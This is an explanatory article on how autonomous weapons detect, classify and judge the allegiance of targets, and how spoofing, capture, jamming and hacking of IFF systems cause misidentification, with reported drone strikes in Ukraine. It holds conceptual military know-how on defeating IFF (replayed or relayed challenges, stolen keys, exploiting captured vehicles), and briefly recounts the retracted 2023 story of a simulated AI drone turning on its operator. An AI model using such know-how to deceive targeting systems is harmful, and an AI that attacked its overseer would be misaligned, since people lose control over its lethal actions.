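# How spoofing, capture and hacking cause autonomous weapons to misidentify targets

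## How an autonomous weapon decides what to attack

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Some are drones that circle over an area until their software recognises a target, and others are missile batteries that can fire at incoming aircraft by themselves. People decide when and where to switch the weapon on. Its software then has to work out from cameras, radar and radio whether an object is an enemy tank, a friendly tank or a farmer's truck. The software can misidentify objects without interference, but an adversary can also cause errors by faking the signals the weapon relies on, using equipment captured from the weapon's own side, or breaking into the software.

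Armed forces keep people in the process in one of three ways: a person authorises each attack, can stop an attack that the machine would otherwise carry out, or only sets limits before launch, such as an area, a time window or a list of target types. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, called these semi-autonomous, supervised autonomous and fully autonomous operation; military writers also speak of a human in, on or out of the loop. Preset limits can be as simple as a hand-drawn map, which a Swedish drone relied on when it picked and bombed its own target (Amir, 2026, *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*).

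A weapon that waits for a person's approval is not strictly autonomous, but it is still relevant here because the machine recognises the target, the person largely judges the machine's results, and radio links fail. A drone that loses its link can abandon the attack or continue under preset limits. If it continues, only the inputs from before launch remain relevant to legal liability, as Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) notes of jammed drones in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*.

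### From detection to attack

A loitering drone is an aircraft that circles until it finds a target and then dives into it with its warhead. A crew might send one to hunt tanks along a stretch of road. In this example, the drone carries a camera, a heat sensor and a radio that can challenge vehicles to identify themselves, though many small drones have no such radio.

The software first detects a patch of the image that differs from the background, such as a warm shape on cold ground, without yet identifying what it is. Whoever set up the software had to choose how faint a patch could be and still count. Counting fainter patches helps the software find tanks under trees, but also makes it pick out more cows and burnt-out cars.

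Tracking software links detections from successive frames into a track, a running record of one object's position, movement and presumed identity. The shape at the bend in one frame and the shape ten metres further on in the next are probably the same vehicle, so the software joins them. Something as ordinary as two vehicles passing close to each other can make the software swap them, so that it applies its conclusions about the first to the second.

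The weapon then performs target classification, which assigns the object to a category. A model trained on many labelled pictures gives the object a score for each category it knows, such as 0.91 for tank, 0.07 for truck and very little for anything else. These scores rank the known categories, but a score of 0.91 does not guarantee that 91 out of 100 such objects are tanks, especially when the scene looks unlike the training pictures. A model trained without pictures of combine harvesters may give one a fairly high score for "tank". Colijn and Podar (2025) argue in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* that the promised gains in precision depend entirely on sorting potential targets into categories, and that regulators should therefore concentrate on the classifying algorithm.

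The drone then has to determine whose tank it is, using separate evidence. Finally, the software checks the object against the preset limits, and if the object passes, the drone dives to attack while the tracker holds the aim point.

Each step treats the previous step's output as correct, so an early mistake can carry through to the attack. Uncertainty can also be lost between steps. For example, a warm shape that is probably a tank, and probably the enemy's, can become simply a target with coordinates. If the weapon requires approval, a person decides just before the drone dives. If it allows a veto, a person can abort the dive. Preset limits are chosen before the drone detects anything, when nobody yet knows what it will find.

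### Type, allegiance and two kinds of mistake

The most important fact about a potential target is its allegiance, meaning the side it is serving now. Even a perfect classifier could not determine this from the object's type. Russia and Ukraine both use tanks of Soviet design, and "tank" is a correct label for either side's. Allegiance can also change in an afternoon, when one crew abandons a vehicle and the other side tows it away.

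A weapon can draw on four kinds of evidence about allegiance:

- an electronic reply, through IFF (identification friend or foe), a radio challenge that friendly platforms answer with an expected, usually encrypted, reply;
- a signature, meaning the visual, thermal, radar or radio features by which a sensor recognises an object, which helps with allegiance only where the two sides use different equipment or markings;
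- position and behaviour, such as a tank that comes out of enemy lines and heads for friendly trenches;
- reports from other platforms, for instance a track from a friendly radar that arrives with a label already attached.

An autonomous weapon can make two kinds of mistake about allegiance. It can class a hostile object as friendly (a false friend), or class a friendly, civilian or otherwise protected object as a hostile target (a false enemy).

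When a defender mistakes an enemy drone for a friendly one, the attack gets through. In January 2024, a drone struck Tower 22, an American outpost in Jordan, and killed US troops. *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly* (Baldor and Madhani, 2024) describes preliminary reports which suggested that the defenders may have taken it for an American drone returning to base. When an attacking drone mistakes an enemy tank for a friendly one, the immediate harm is smaller because the drone flies on, but the tank may later kill people.

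Mistaking someone for an enemy can lead to civilian deaths or fratricide, an accidental attack on one's own or allied forces. New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) recounts how Kuwait shot down three American F-15s in March 2026, killing nobody but costing the United States nearly a quarter of a billion dollars within minutes. The incident shows what is at stake when a person or machine misjudges whose side a target is on, though it is not evidence about autonomous weapons or deception.

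### Weighing the evidence

None of the four kinds of evidence is conclusive, so the drone has to combine uncertain clues. Bayes' rule, the standard result in probability for revising a belief in the light of evidence, describes how to do it. In its odds form it is one multiplication:

odds that the object is hostile, after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that an object is hostile before accounting for the evidence. The likelihood ratio is how often a hostile object would produce that evidence, divided by how often a friendly object would. A ratio above 1 raises the odds that the object is hostile, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves them unchanged.

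Suppose, for illustration, that four out of five tanks on the drone's stretch of road are enemy tanks, which gives prior odds of 4 to 1 for hostile. Friendly tanks answer the radio challenge correctly 95 times in 100, and enemy tanks do so once in 1,000. If a tank replies correctly, the likelihood ratio is 0.001 divided by 0.95, and the odds shift from 4 to 1 for hostile to about 237 to 1 for friendly, so the drone should not attack it.

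Now suppose the tank stays silent. Enemy tanks stay silent 999 times in 1,000 and friendly ones 5 times in 100, so the ratio is about 20 and the odds that the tank is hostile rise to 80 to 1. Far behind friendly lines, if only one tank in 51 is hostile, the prior odds are 1 to 50, and the same silence raises them to just 20 to 50, a 29 per cent chance that the tank is an enemy. Silence does not help distinguish an enemy truck from a civilian one, because neither carries the equipment to answer, so the ratio is 1.

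The odds at which an attack makes sense depend on how bad each kind of mistake is. If commanders regard mistaking a friend for an enemy as ten times as bad as mistaking an enemy for a friend, the drone should attack only when the odds that the target is hostile exceed 10 to 1. The odds are high enough for the silent tank on the contested road, but not for the one in the rear.

Deception makes the weapon's likelihood ratio wrong. Suppose the enemy has seized working radios and one enemy tank in five can now give the correct reply. The true ratio is then 0.2 divided by 0.95, and a correct reply leaves a 46 per cent chance that the tank is hostile. A drone that still uses the old ratio will treat the reply as near-certain proof that the tank is friendly. Its method of calculation is still sound and the reply may be technically flawless, but enemies can now produce that reply more often, and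 the drone cannot detect this from the reply itself.

A drone can multiply several clues together only if they are separate. Suppose a friendly radar reports a hostile tank and a command post repeats the radar's report. A drone that counts both reports has counted one clue twice, and an adversary who corrupts the radar corrupts both. Independent evidence protects against this because it is information about a target that does not pass through the channel the adversary may have corrupted.

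Real software does not have to do this calculation explicitly. But a classifier's score threshold, or a rule to engage anything in a zone if it fails to reply, still depends on assumptions about priors and ratios, even if nobody wrote them down.

### How an adversary corrupts the evidence

Spoofing means feeding a sensor or receiver false data that it processes as real, such as a counterfeit navigation signal that makes a drone miscalculate its position. The weapon's parts all work, but the false data leads to a wrong result.

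Capture is the physical seizure of a platform, with whatever keys, software and data it carries. The platform's signal may still be genuine, as with the seized radios above, but an opponent now controls it. Capture can also help with the other methods, since stolen keys make it easier to fake replies and an opponent can study stolen software to learn what a weapon looks for.

Cyber compromise is unauthorised access that lets an adversary alter or control a platform's software, data or messages. The adversary may compromise the weapon itself, or a friendly radar or command post that then sends the weapon false reports over a trusted link.

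Jamming differs from all of these because it blocks a signal with noise instead of replacing it with a false one. A receiver can often detect that noise, whereas a good fake looks like normal service. But if the noise blocks a friendly tank's reply, a drone that ignores the jamming will rate the silent tank hostile at 80 to 1. A better design would account for everyone appearing silent under jamming, and would set the ratio back to about 1.

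Autonomous weapons can misidentify targets without any interference from an adversary. Colijn and Podar describe data drift, in which conditions come to differ from the data the model was trained on, for example because military uniforms change during a long war. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* describes another accidental error, in which an American Patriot battery classed a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile and shot it down in 2003. New training data can correct drift, but an opponent who studies the weapon will look for another weakness.

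### Autonomous weapons in use

In 2016 Scharre wrote that autonomous weapons generally did not exist. That is no longer true, although the evidence is much better for some cases than for others.

One early claim is that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone hunted down retreating soldiers loyal to General Khalifa Haftar in Libya in 2020. Asia Times cites the analyst Zachary Kallenborn, who noted in 2021 that if anyone died in the attack, it would be the first killing by an autonomous weapon. Nobody has confirmed that anyone died.

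On 10 June 2026, Matthew Sparkes reported in New Scientist that Ukraine had sent ten autonomous quadcopters against Russian positions near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar about two years earlier. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, head of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, made the claim at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. SOFX's *Ukraine’s AI-Powered ‘Terminator’ Drones Made First Killings Without Human Control* (2026) reports that the drones flew several kilometres to a designated area before switching to what Kokhanovskyy called "Terminator mode". From then on, they had no link to an operator and sent back no video. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) quotes him as saying, "Everything it sees will be killed". Human pilots later flew other drones over the area and concluded that the ten had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

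This account comes from one man, the drone maker Kokhanovskyy. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) describes the mission as a one-off and adds the caveat "if true". Kyiv has not confirmed the test and probably will not, according to Gerald Mako in Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026). Ukraine officially prohibits the use of AI in the final stage of an attack. The death count was inferred afterwards because no camera feed recorded the strikes. Kokhanovskyy's account is detailed, and he had little obvious reason to disclose a breach of his own government's policy, so it deserves some weight, but only as testimony.

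There is better evidence from Zaporizhzhia. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a gas station in the Ukrainian city and killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. The New York Times published an investigation on 24 August, which Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarizes in detail. The findings come from Ukrainian forensic investigators, military officials and drone specialists, who studied the wreckage of that drone and of other Molniyas, the same model, that had hit the city. They found cameras and Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, small civilian computers that cost a few hundred dollars, but no antennas for contact with an operator. The 6 July drone had flown in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals.

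A missing antenna shows that nobody was steering the drone, but a drone that flies blindly to fixed coordinates needs no antenna either. The case that this one chose its own target depends on its software, which the Russians had left unencrypted. Ukrainian experts reported finding terrain images for navigation and code showing which kinds of objects the drone was trained to recognise and attack. They believe an operator sent it to a particular gas station and the drone selected the final aim point, probably propane tanks. It failed to clear a building near the station and exploded beside it, as The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports.

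Outsiders have checked parts of this. Times reporters saw and photographed the modules in two similar drones, though their article does not show the wreck of the drone that killed the three people. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the hardware was its own. The public has only the Ukrainian experts' word for what the code contains. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, called the attack the first documented instance of a Russian autonomous drone killing civilians. The experts behind the Times report believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop, according to Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*.

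No published account of either case mentions spoofing, capture or hacking as a cause. In Zaporizhzhia, people reportedly chose a gas station as the target and the drone hit an obstacle on the way to it, so it does not appear to have misclassified anything.

In both cases, the drones appear to have skipped the allegiance step. A propane tank has no allegiance to identify, and the quadcopters near Bakhmut, if Kokhanovskyy is right, had orders to treat everything in the area as hostile. People had settled allegiance in advance by choosing the area, so in terms of Bayes' rule, the judgment that a target was hostile rested entirely on the prior odds. Such a weapon is only as safe as its information about where it is and who else has entered the area since launch.

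Use of autonomous targeting is spreading, though mostly in a more limited form. The Russian and Ukrainian armies have used machine vision at scale only to lock onto a target after an operator has chosen it, according to Meduza. Ukraine says Russia has been testing the autonomous version in Zaporizhzhia since May 2026. Ukrainian forces are testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently, according to former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov. Radio Slobodna Evropa's *Ukrajina testira dronove s umjetnom inteligencijom* (2026) reports that Ukrainian military officials say people still decide on lethal force. That is hard to reconcile with Fedorov's account, unless the officials count choosing an area as the decision.

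### Has anyone turned such a weapon on its own side?

As of December 2026 there is no confirmed public case of an autonomous weapon that an adversary deceived into attacking its own side. The story people most often mistake for one involved no deception by an enemy. In June 2023 news outlets around the world reported that an AI drone had "killed" its operator in a US Air Force simulation because the operator could overrule its decision to fire. The original report was retracted after a day, as Wood (2023) recounts. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the officer who told the story, had been describing a thought experiment, according to Demarest (2023), in *Air Force official's musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral*.

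The lack of a known case is less reassuring than it sounds, because weapons that choose their own targets have seen little combat so far, most of it in one war. Mako points out that a drone without a data link may produce no operator logs or video, which makes it very hard to work out why it struck a particular target. An army whose drone hit its own troops would have to determine from incomplete evidence whether the cause was a fake signal, a software fault or a bad map, and would then have strong reason to keep the answer secret. Even the Bakhmut test, which Kokhanovskyy describes as a success, took two years to become public.

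Scharre warned that hacking and "enemy behavioral manipulation" were among the possible causes of mass fratricide, in which many weapons turn on friendly forces together, because weapons of one type share their flaws. If one copy of the software accepts a false signal, the other copies will tend to accept it too, whereas a soldier who falls for a trick makes one mistake that the next soldier may not repeat. Without a person to authorise each shot, a single weapon could, in Scharre's extreme case, keep attacking the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition.

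## Electronic friend-or-foe signals: missing, faked and stolen replies

Most evidence about allegiance is incidental, such as the shape of a turret or the direction a vehicle is driving, but engineers designed identification friend or foe (IFF) systems to show a shooter which platforms are friendly. Aircraft have carried IFF since the Second World War, and armed forces have learned many of the ways it can fail. An autonomous weapon is exposed to those failures if it sends IFF challenges itself or relies on tracks from a radar that does.

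### How IFF works

In an IFF system, an interrogator sends a challenge and a transponder on the other platform sends the reply. Interrogators generally cost more, so some aircraft carry only a transponder and can identify themselves but not check others.

Suppose an air-defence battery detects an aircraft it does not recognise. The exchange then runs as follows:

1. The battery's radar measures the aircraft's direction and distance, and the interrogator sends a coded challenge in that direction.
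2. The aircraft's transponder checks the challenge using a secret key that friendly forces share. If the challenge fails the check, the transponder stays silent.
3. If the challenge passes, the transponder uses the key to produce a reply and broadcasts it in all directions.
4. The interrogator checks that the reply is correct, that it came from the right direction and that it arrived on time. Radio signals travel at the speed of light, so a reply from an aircraft at a known distance should arrive within a narrow, predictable window.
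5. The battery's software labels the track friendly if the reply passes, and unknown if it does not.

A fighter pilot usually uses identification friend or foe (IFF) late in an encounter. Asia Times quotes a speaker from the manufacturer Raytheon, who said the pilot first relies on other platforms' sensors because the target is too far away, and activates IFF only after closing in.

The Defense Security Cooperation Agency's *Information on Identification, Friend or Foe (IFF) Systems* (2018), a Pentagon policy memo, describes IFF as a way to identify whether a platform is "friendly or unknown". There is no "hostile" label, so somebody still has to decide what to do about unknown platforms. With an autonomous weapon, that person decides before launch and writes the decision into the weapon's rules.

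### Why silence does not identify an enemy

In the 1991 Gulf War, friendly fire killed 35 of the 148 Americans who died in combat, or 24 per cent. At Congress's request, the Office of Technology Assessment examined the problem in *Who Goes There* (1993), whose reasoning about IFF still applies. The study distinguishes cooperative identification, in which the target answers a challenge or displays a marking, from non-cooperative identification, in which the shooter works from the target's signature without its help. One chapter, *Avoiding Fratricide*, concludes that cooperative systems are "really just friend identifiers". An aircraft that does not reply may be an enemy, a neutral or a friend whose transponder is not working.

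As with the silent tank, the chance that a silent aircraft is friendly depends on how many of the aircraft in the area are friendly. Suppose that friendly aircraft reply 98 per cent of the time and enemy aircraft never do. If half of 1,000 aircraft are friendly, 10 friends and 500 enemies will be silent, so a silent aircraft has only a 2 per cent chance of being friendly. If 990 of the 1,000 are friendly and the equipment works just as well, about 20 friends and 10 enemies will be silent, and the chance rises to 66 per cent. A weapon that fired on every silent aircraft would then destroy about two friends for each enemy.

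Another chapter of the study, *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets*, applies this reasoning to wars in which the United States controls the air and concludes that a failure to reply will probably not justify shooting an aircraft down. A crew may notice over several days that enemy aircraft have stopped coming, but an autonomous weapon with a fixed rule about missing replies will keep applying it until somebody rewrites it.

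Armed forces already use different rules in different places. American naval crews defending an aircraft carrier in wartime treat an approaching aircraft as hostile unless it can show that it is friendly or at least no threat, because one attacker that gets through could disable the ship and the aircraft aboard. NATO pilots defending a wide area during the Cold War expected to wait for positive evidence that an aircraft was hostile, because another layer of defences would get a chance at any enemy they let pass. IFF is therefore much more useful to the carrier's crew, since it identifies friends they would otherwise shoot. The area defender already assumes that an unknown aircraft might be friendly and needs some way to recognise an enemy.

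Commanders can also reduce their dependence on replies by keeping friendly aircraft out of an area, so that a missile battery can treat anything that enters as hostile. Friendly aircraft cross through corridors, which commanders have to move often because an enemy watching the traffic can find them. This works only if pilots stay out of the restricted area, and in the Gulf War they frequently did not. Patriot batteries killed no friendly aircraft in that war because they had standing orders not to fire at any aircraft. As the Office of Technology Assessment notes, they therefore played almost no part in air defence.

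### Friends who do not answer

The simplest failure is a broken transponder. An IFF fault contributed to the 2003 loss of the British Tornado, and battle damage can also disable a transponder. A working transponder also won't reply if it holds the wrong key, for example because the crew missed a scheduled key change.

Changing keys used to be laborious. Crews of the Mark XII, the American system in service in 1993, worked from printed keys and set the values into the equipment mechanically. Some air-defence units in Europe complained that handling secret keys was so onerous that it stifled training with IFF. Electronic loading removes much of this work, but it does not help a unit that has been out of contact since the last key change, and such a unit is likely to be in heavy fighting.

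An identification can also be lost on the shooter's side. In June 2013 American and allied forces tested a newer IFF standard, Mode 5, in a large exercise off the US East Coast, flying 272 sorties. DOT&E's *Mark XIIA Mode 5 IFF*, a report by the Pentagon's weapons-testing office, says that the Aegis air-defence system on a Navy warship could not come online at the start of its part in the exercise because the published instructions for starting its interrogator were wrong. Some command aircraft and control centres could identify a friend but could not pass the result directly over Link 16, the military data link, because the services had installed different versions of the message standard. An autonomous weapon that takes its tracks from a network could then attack a friend even though another platform had received a valid reply.

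Mode 5 includes a safeguard called lethal interrogation that prevents some of these errors. Just before firing, the shooter sends a special final challenge, which a friendly transponder answers even if its crew has put it on standby. This suits autonomous weapons well because the designer can make the challenge compulsory before release. It cannot protect a friend whose transponder has failed or lost its keys. The shooter's system must also support the feature, and DOT&E found in the 2013 test that both Patriot and Aegis needed to improve their ability to use it.

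Jamming can block replies from many friends at once, and American users considered the Mark XII easy to jam. A weapon that ignores missing replies during jamming has to identify targets by other means or hold its fire.

### Replies that lead the enemy to a target

Crews sometimes switch off their transponders on purpose. Several experienced pilots told the Office of Technology Assessment that they had done so in Vietnam as soon as they entered enemy airspace, and others reported doing it later on missions around the Mediterranean. They feared that a challenge, even one from their own side, would make the transponder broadcast a reply and reveal their position.

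The fear was well founded in the Second World War. *German Sigint Success in World War II*, an extract from a post-war US Army report that the National Security Agency later declassified, describes how German signals intelligence succeeded with IFF.

Near the end of 1940, German listening stations on the Channel coast picked up signals from an unknown device on British aircraft. The Germans soon learned from intercepted messages and prisoners that it was a friend-or-foe identification set. Each set contained an explosive charge to keep it out of German hands. A rough landing often set off the charge, and the Germans got an intact set only when a British pilot landed at an airfield in Normandy, thinking it was his home base.

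The Germans found their best use of IFF by accident. To escape Allied jamming, they introduced a new radar that worked on the same frequencies as the Allied transponders and triggered them. Crews at first ignored the odd mark this made on their screens. Once they understood it, they trained on captured sets, and the replies nearly doubled the range at which they could follow Allied aircraft. The replies also let them tell units apart. In Italy they learned to distinguish a British bomber group from a transport group that supplied partisans, although both kept excellent radio discipline. They could then predict the course of a raid or work out where partisans were gathering.

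The British did much the same to the Germans with a transmitter called Perfectos. It triggered German IFF sets, and Mosquito fighters homed in on the replies. The Germans cut back their use of IFF once they realised what was happening, which made it harder for them to recognise their own aircraft.

The main countermeasure is to encrypt the challenge as well as the reply, so that a transponder answers only challenges with a valid code. Mode 4, the encrypted part of the Mark XII, did this. The Office of Technology Assessment still identified two ways around it: an enemy could record a genuine challenge and send it again, or transmit large numbers of guesses in the hope that one was valid. Changing the codes quickly makes a recorded challenge useless and leaves less time for guessing. A transponder can also reply with no more power than the distance requires, so that fewer enemy receivers detect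 it.

When a friendly aircraft replies to a genuine challenge, it still emits a radio signal that an enemy may detect, even if the enemy cannot read it. Army Recognition's *New Raytheon IFF transponders will help protect pilots from friendly fire* (2023) explains that an aircraft that stops transmitting is harder for the enemy to find but also harder for allies to identify. In the example where 99 per cent of aircraft are friendly, if fear of detection raises the share of friendly aircraft that stay silent from one in fifty to one in ten, a silent aircraft is friendly 91 per cent of the time.

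### Copied and relayed replies

An enemy can try to pass as a friend by reusing a genuine reply. The crudest method is to record one and play it back later. Encryption alone does not prevent this, because the enemy can copy the reply without understanding it.

The defence against recorded replies is to make each one expire quickly. In the late 1960s the US Navy flight-tested a system called TACIT, which changed codes automatically and so fast that a recorded code was obsolete before an enemy could retransmit it. The Pentagon planned to build the same capability into the Mark XV, the intended successor to the Mark XII, with every transponder in a theatre of war switching codes at the same time, perhaps once a second. The Pentagon cancelled the Mark XV in 1990 because of its cost and complexity, but the idea survived in Mode 5, which uses what the Defense Security Cooperation Agency calls time-dependent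 authentication and, according to Armada International, changes its code every few seconds.

Relaying is harder to stop. The enemy passes a live challenge to a friendly aircraft elsewhere and sends that aircraft's reply back to the shooter. The reply is fresh and correctly encrypted because a real friend produced it. But the detour can reveal the relay, since it takes extra time and may bring the reply in from the wrong direction. The interrogator can therefore reject replies that arrive too late for the distance its radar has measured.

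Strict time limits require every platform to have an accurate clock. The Office of Technology Assessment called synchronisation across thousands of platforms a major technical challenge, although it thought modern electronics made the task possible. If a friendly aircraft's clock has drifted, a strict interrogator will reject its reply and the aircraft will be treated as unknown. A looser limit accepts that aircraft but also allows more time for a relayed reply to arrive. Engineers setting the limit must therefore trade false friends against false enemies, as they would when setting a classifier's score threshold.

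### Stolen keys and captured sets

Fast-changing codes do not help if the enemy holds the key that generates them. Like the seized radios in the tank example, a captured transponder with a current key gives a genuine reply, which arrives on time and from the position where the radar detects the aircraft.

Suppose, again for illustration, that half of 1,000 aircraft are friendly, that friends reply 98 per cent of the time, and that stolen keys allow 20 per cent of enemies to reply. Friends then send 490 valid replies and enemies send 100, so 17 per cent of valid replies come from enemies, up from zero before the theft. If 99 per cent of the aircraft are friendly, the same theft means that only about 0.2 per cent of valid replies come from enemies. That average is little reassurance to a defender, because an enemy with a few working keys will probably save them for an important attack.

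The theft of a key can also lead to attacks on friends. Once commanders learn that a key is compromised, they have to stop accepting it and issue another. Friendly platforms that have not yet received the new key will fail the check, and a weapon programmed to treat unknown platforms as hostile may attack them. An autonomous weapon already in the air without a data link cannot be updated, so it will keep accepting the old key until that key expires and may treat an enemy using it as a friend.

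Armed forces have tried several ways to limit the damage:

- Destroying the equipment. The wartime charges did this, but pilots regularly pressed the wrong switch and blew up their own sets, until somebody secured the destruct switch with a thin wire.
- Erasing or removing the keys. General Dynamics Mission Systems' *KIV-78*, a product page, describes a small encryption unit that a crew can detach, leaving the rest of the IFF equipment unclassified. A crew that surrenders in a hurry, or a drone that crashes with its power still on, may do neither.
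- Letting keys expire. A short life limits how long a stolen key is useful, at the cost of more frequent deliveries and more friends who miss one.
- Splitting the keys during delivery. The National Security Agency was developing a system in 1992 that would send out partial keys, useless on their own, from which a local computer would generate the real ones. This protects keys on the way to the front but not after someone has loaded them into a platform.

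Replacing a key is much easier than replacing the equipment. The Office of Technology Assessment saw a problem with giving the equipment to temporary allies, such as Syria in the Gulf War coalition. The United States could cut off a former ally's access by changing the keys, but that country would keep the hardware and could learn from it or run it with its own keys.

The Soviet Union faced the same problem on 6 September 1976, when Lieutenant Viktor Belenko flew a MiG-25 interceptor from a base near Vladivostok to Hakodate in northern Japan and asked for asylum in the United States. The aircraft was among the most secret in the Soviet air force and carried an IFF transponder, according to The National Interest's *Russian Pilot Defected with MiG-25 Foxbat Fighter Jet*. Japanese and American technicians took the aircraft apart and studied it in detail. Japan shipped it back that November in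 about 40 boxes, and the Soviets said some 20 pieces were missing.

According to later accounts, the Soviet Union responded by rushing replacement IFF equipment into service across its forces. Such retrospective accounts deserve some caution, but the response makes sense. New keys would have made any codes aboard the aircraft useless. They would not have made the transponder's design secret again, and Soviet officials had no way to find out how much the technicians had learned. Belenko's flight also showed that changing keys cannot stop a pilot from defecting with valid ones, since the aircraft is authorized to carry them until he defects.

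### Checking a reply against other evidence

Since IFF recognises only friends, the Office of Technology Assessment recommended combining it with non-cooperative methods that can recognise enemies. A jet engine's spinning blades slightly alter the radar echo in a way that is characteristic of the engine type. But different aircraft can share an engine, as the civilian Boeing 757 and the military C-17 transport do. Radio emissions can also help, as can high-resolution radar images if someone has catalogued how each aircraft looks from every angle. In exercises on test ranges at the time, a few per cent of the targets that such methods identified as hostile were friendly.

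Combining two imperfect identification methods can greatly reduce the risk to friends. In the study's example, two systems each mistake 10 per cent of friends for enemies. If the shooter fires only when both identify a target as hostile, 1 per cent of friends are at risk. This assumes that the errors are independent, which they may not be, according to the study. For example, battle damage can disable an aircraft's transponder and change its radar signature at the same time.

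The arrangement protects friends from accidents but does little against stolen keys. A valid reply is enough to clear a target, so an enemy has to deceive only one of the two systems. The study also suggested using expensive sensors only on targets that fail to reply. The sensors would then never examine an enemy who replied correctly, so the 20 per cent with stolen keys would get through even if the sensors recognised every enemy they examined.

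A weapon could instead treat a reply as strong evidence that other evidence can outweigh. If an aircraft replies correctly but took off from an enemy airfield, the software could refer the contradiction to a person. This takes up time and sensor capacity and will sometimes cast doubt on a friendly aircraft, so the benefit depends on the likelihood that somebody has stolen a key. Commanders can seldom know that likelihood, but they can tighten the rules after losing a platform with its keys aboard.

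### Mode 5, small drones and ground forces

Mode 5 is now the NATO standard, replacing Mode 4, which dated from the 1950s. The Defense Security Cooperation Agency's 2018 memo scheduled the Mode 4 keys to expire in 2020. Mode 5 has stronger encryption, uses random delays to stop the replies of closely spaced aircraft from overlapping, and lets platforms report their positions.

Adopting the standard involves testing the equipment as well as buying it. NATO's certification policy, as the Italian Ministry of Defence (2025) quotes it, calls for independent testing of the equipment by itself and again after installation, because a badly placed antenna can degrade a transponder that worked on the bench. In October 2026, BAE Systems announced that its new combined interrogator and transponder for the F-16 had passed equipment certification, which cleared the way for tests on the aircraft (D'Urso,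 2026, *BAE Systems’ New IFF System Moves Toward F-16 Integration*).

Small drones have less room and power for a transponder. Unmanned Systems Technology's *Key Considerations for Mode 5 IFF Micro Transponder UAS Implementation* describes a miniature one made by Sagetech Avionics, with certified units already on sale, but says that meeting NATO's requirement is still difficult on smaller airframes. The article promotes the product, so it is better evidence that such equipment exists than that many drones carry it.

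Cheap drones also raise a security problem that miniaturisation does not solve. Armies expect to lose many of them, often behind enemy lines, and each one that carried a current key would give the enemy another chance to capture that key. Leaving IFF off the drones avoids this risk, but air defences must then tell friendly drones from enemy ones by flight plan, position or appearance, a method that may have failed at Tower 22.

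*Who Goes There* observed in 1993 that engineers were only then developing question-and-answer IFF systems for land vehicles, half a century after aircraft got them. Much of the Mode 5 equipment that ground forces use identifies aircraft. DOT&E names the Patriot missile system and the Sentinel radar as examples, and RTX, Raytheon's parent company, sells compact interrogators for short-range and shoulder-launched air-defence missiles. Such equipment helps soldiers avoid shooting down a friendly helicopter, but it does not identify those soldiers to an armed drone overhead.

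Better IFF for vehicles would prevent only some mistakes. *Who Goes There* includes a US Army breakdown of 58 friendly-fire incidents involving direct fire in the Second World War, Korea and Vietnam. Poor coordination accounted for 45 per cent and misidentification for 26 per cent. The categories overlap in practice, because a unit that strays into the wrong place is easier to mistake for an enemy. In one computer simulation of land combat, friendly fire disappeared if forces had either perfect IFF or perfect knowledge of where everyone was. Real forces have neither, and a drone that hunts vehicles will meet many people who carry no transponder, including infantry and civilians. If its rules treat a missing reply as hostile, it will class them all as enemies.

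## Captured platforms and equipment used by both sides

A drone hunting vehicles that carry no transponder has to identify them largely by appearance. Appearance can reveal a tank's model, but both armies may use that model, and either may have captured tanks from the other. The weapon can therefore attack its own side even when its classifier identifies every tank's model correctly.

### The right label on the wrong tank

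In a hypothetical war zone, the enemy drives 90 tanks of one model and friendly forces drive 10 they have captured. A drone with a perfect recogniser is ordered to attack that model. If it comes across the tanks at random, 10 per cent of its attacks will hit friendly crews. Better cameras and more training pictures would not lower that figure, because the recogniser already identifies the model correctly every time.

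The captured tanks will probably not be spread evenly, since a unit that seizes several has good reason to keep them together and share spare parts. Say 10 tanks of the model are near such a unit and 8 of them are friendly. The same drone would then pick a friendly tank in 80 per cent of cases. An army that tested the drone across the whole front would measure a 10 per cent error rate and get no warning of the higher rate near that unit.

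Across the whole front, the odds that a tank of this model is hostile are 9 to 1, below the 10 to 1 threshold for attacking in the silent tank example. Near the unit with the captured tanks, the odds are 1 to 4. A tank's model is evidence of hostility only if enemy tanks are more likely than friendly ones to be of that model. If the model makes up the same share of both fleets, the likelihood ratio is 1, and identifying the model correctly does not help determine which side the tank is on.

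An army could instead forbid the weapon to attack any model that its own side uses. If friendly forces brought 100 tanks of one model to the war and the enemy has since captured 5, the rule protects the 95 friendly tanks but also makes the weapon classify the captured 5 as friendly every time it detects them. An enemy who notices the rule can put those 5 at the head of an assault, much as an enemy with a few stolen IFF keys would save them for an important attack.

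Some research uses training data that assigns allegiance by equipment type alone. Parrish, Corns and Schreiner (2025), in *Analyzing Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) of Armored Vehicles*, retrained eight ready-made image classifiers on 1,066 pictures. They labelled all Western-made equipment "friend" and everything based on Warsaw Pact designs "foe". The best classifier got 91 per cent of its test pictures right and the worst 59 per cent. All eight scores match whole numbers of pictures out of 32, so the best classifier probably got 29 of 32 right.

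Parrish and colleagues called this accuracy insufficient for many combat situations, and said that anything below 95 per cent would fall short wherever the rules require positive identification of an enemy. But even software with a perfect score would only be telling Western designs from Eastern ones, so it would still class a Ukrainian T-64 as a foe and a Leopard in Russian hands as a friend. Parrish and colleagues also note that the international arms trade has made a vehicle's silhouette a poor guide to its owner.

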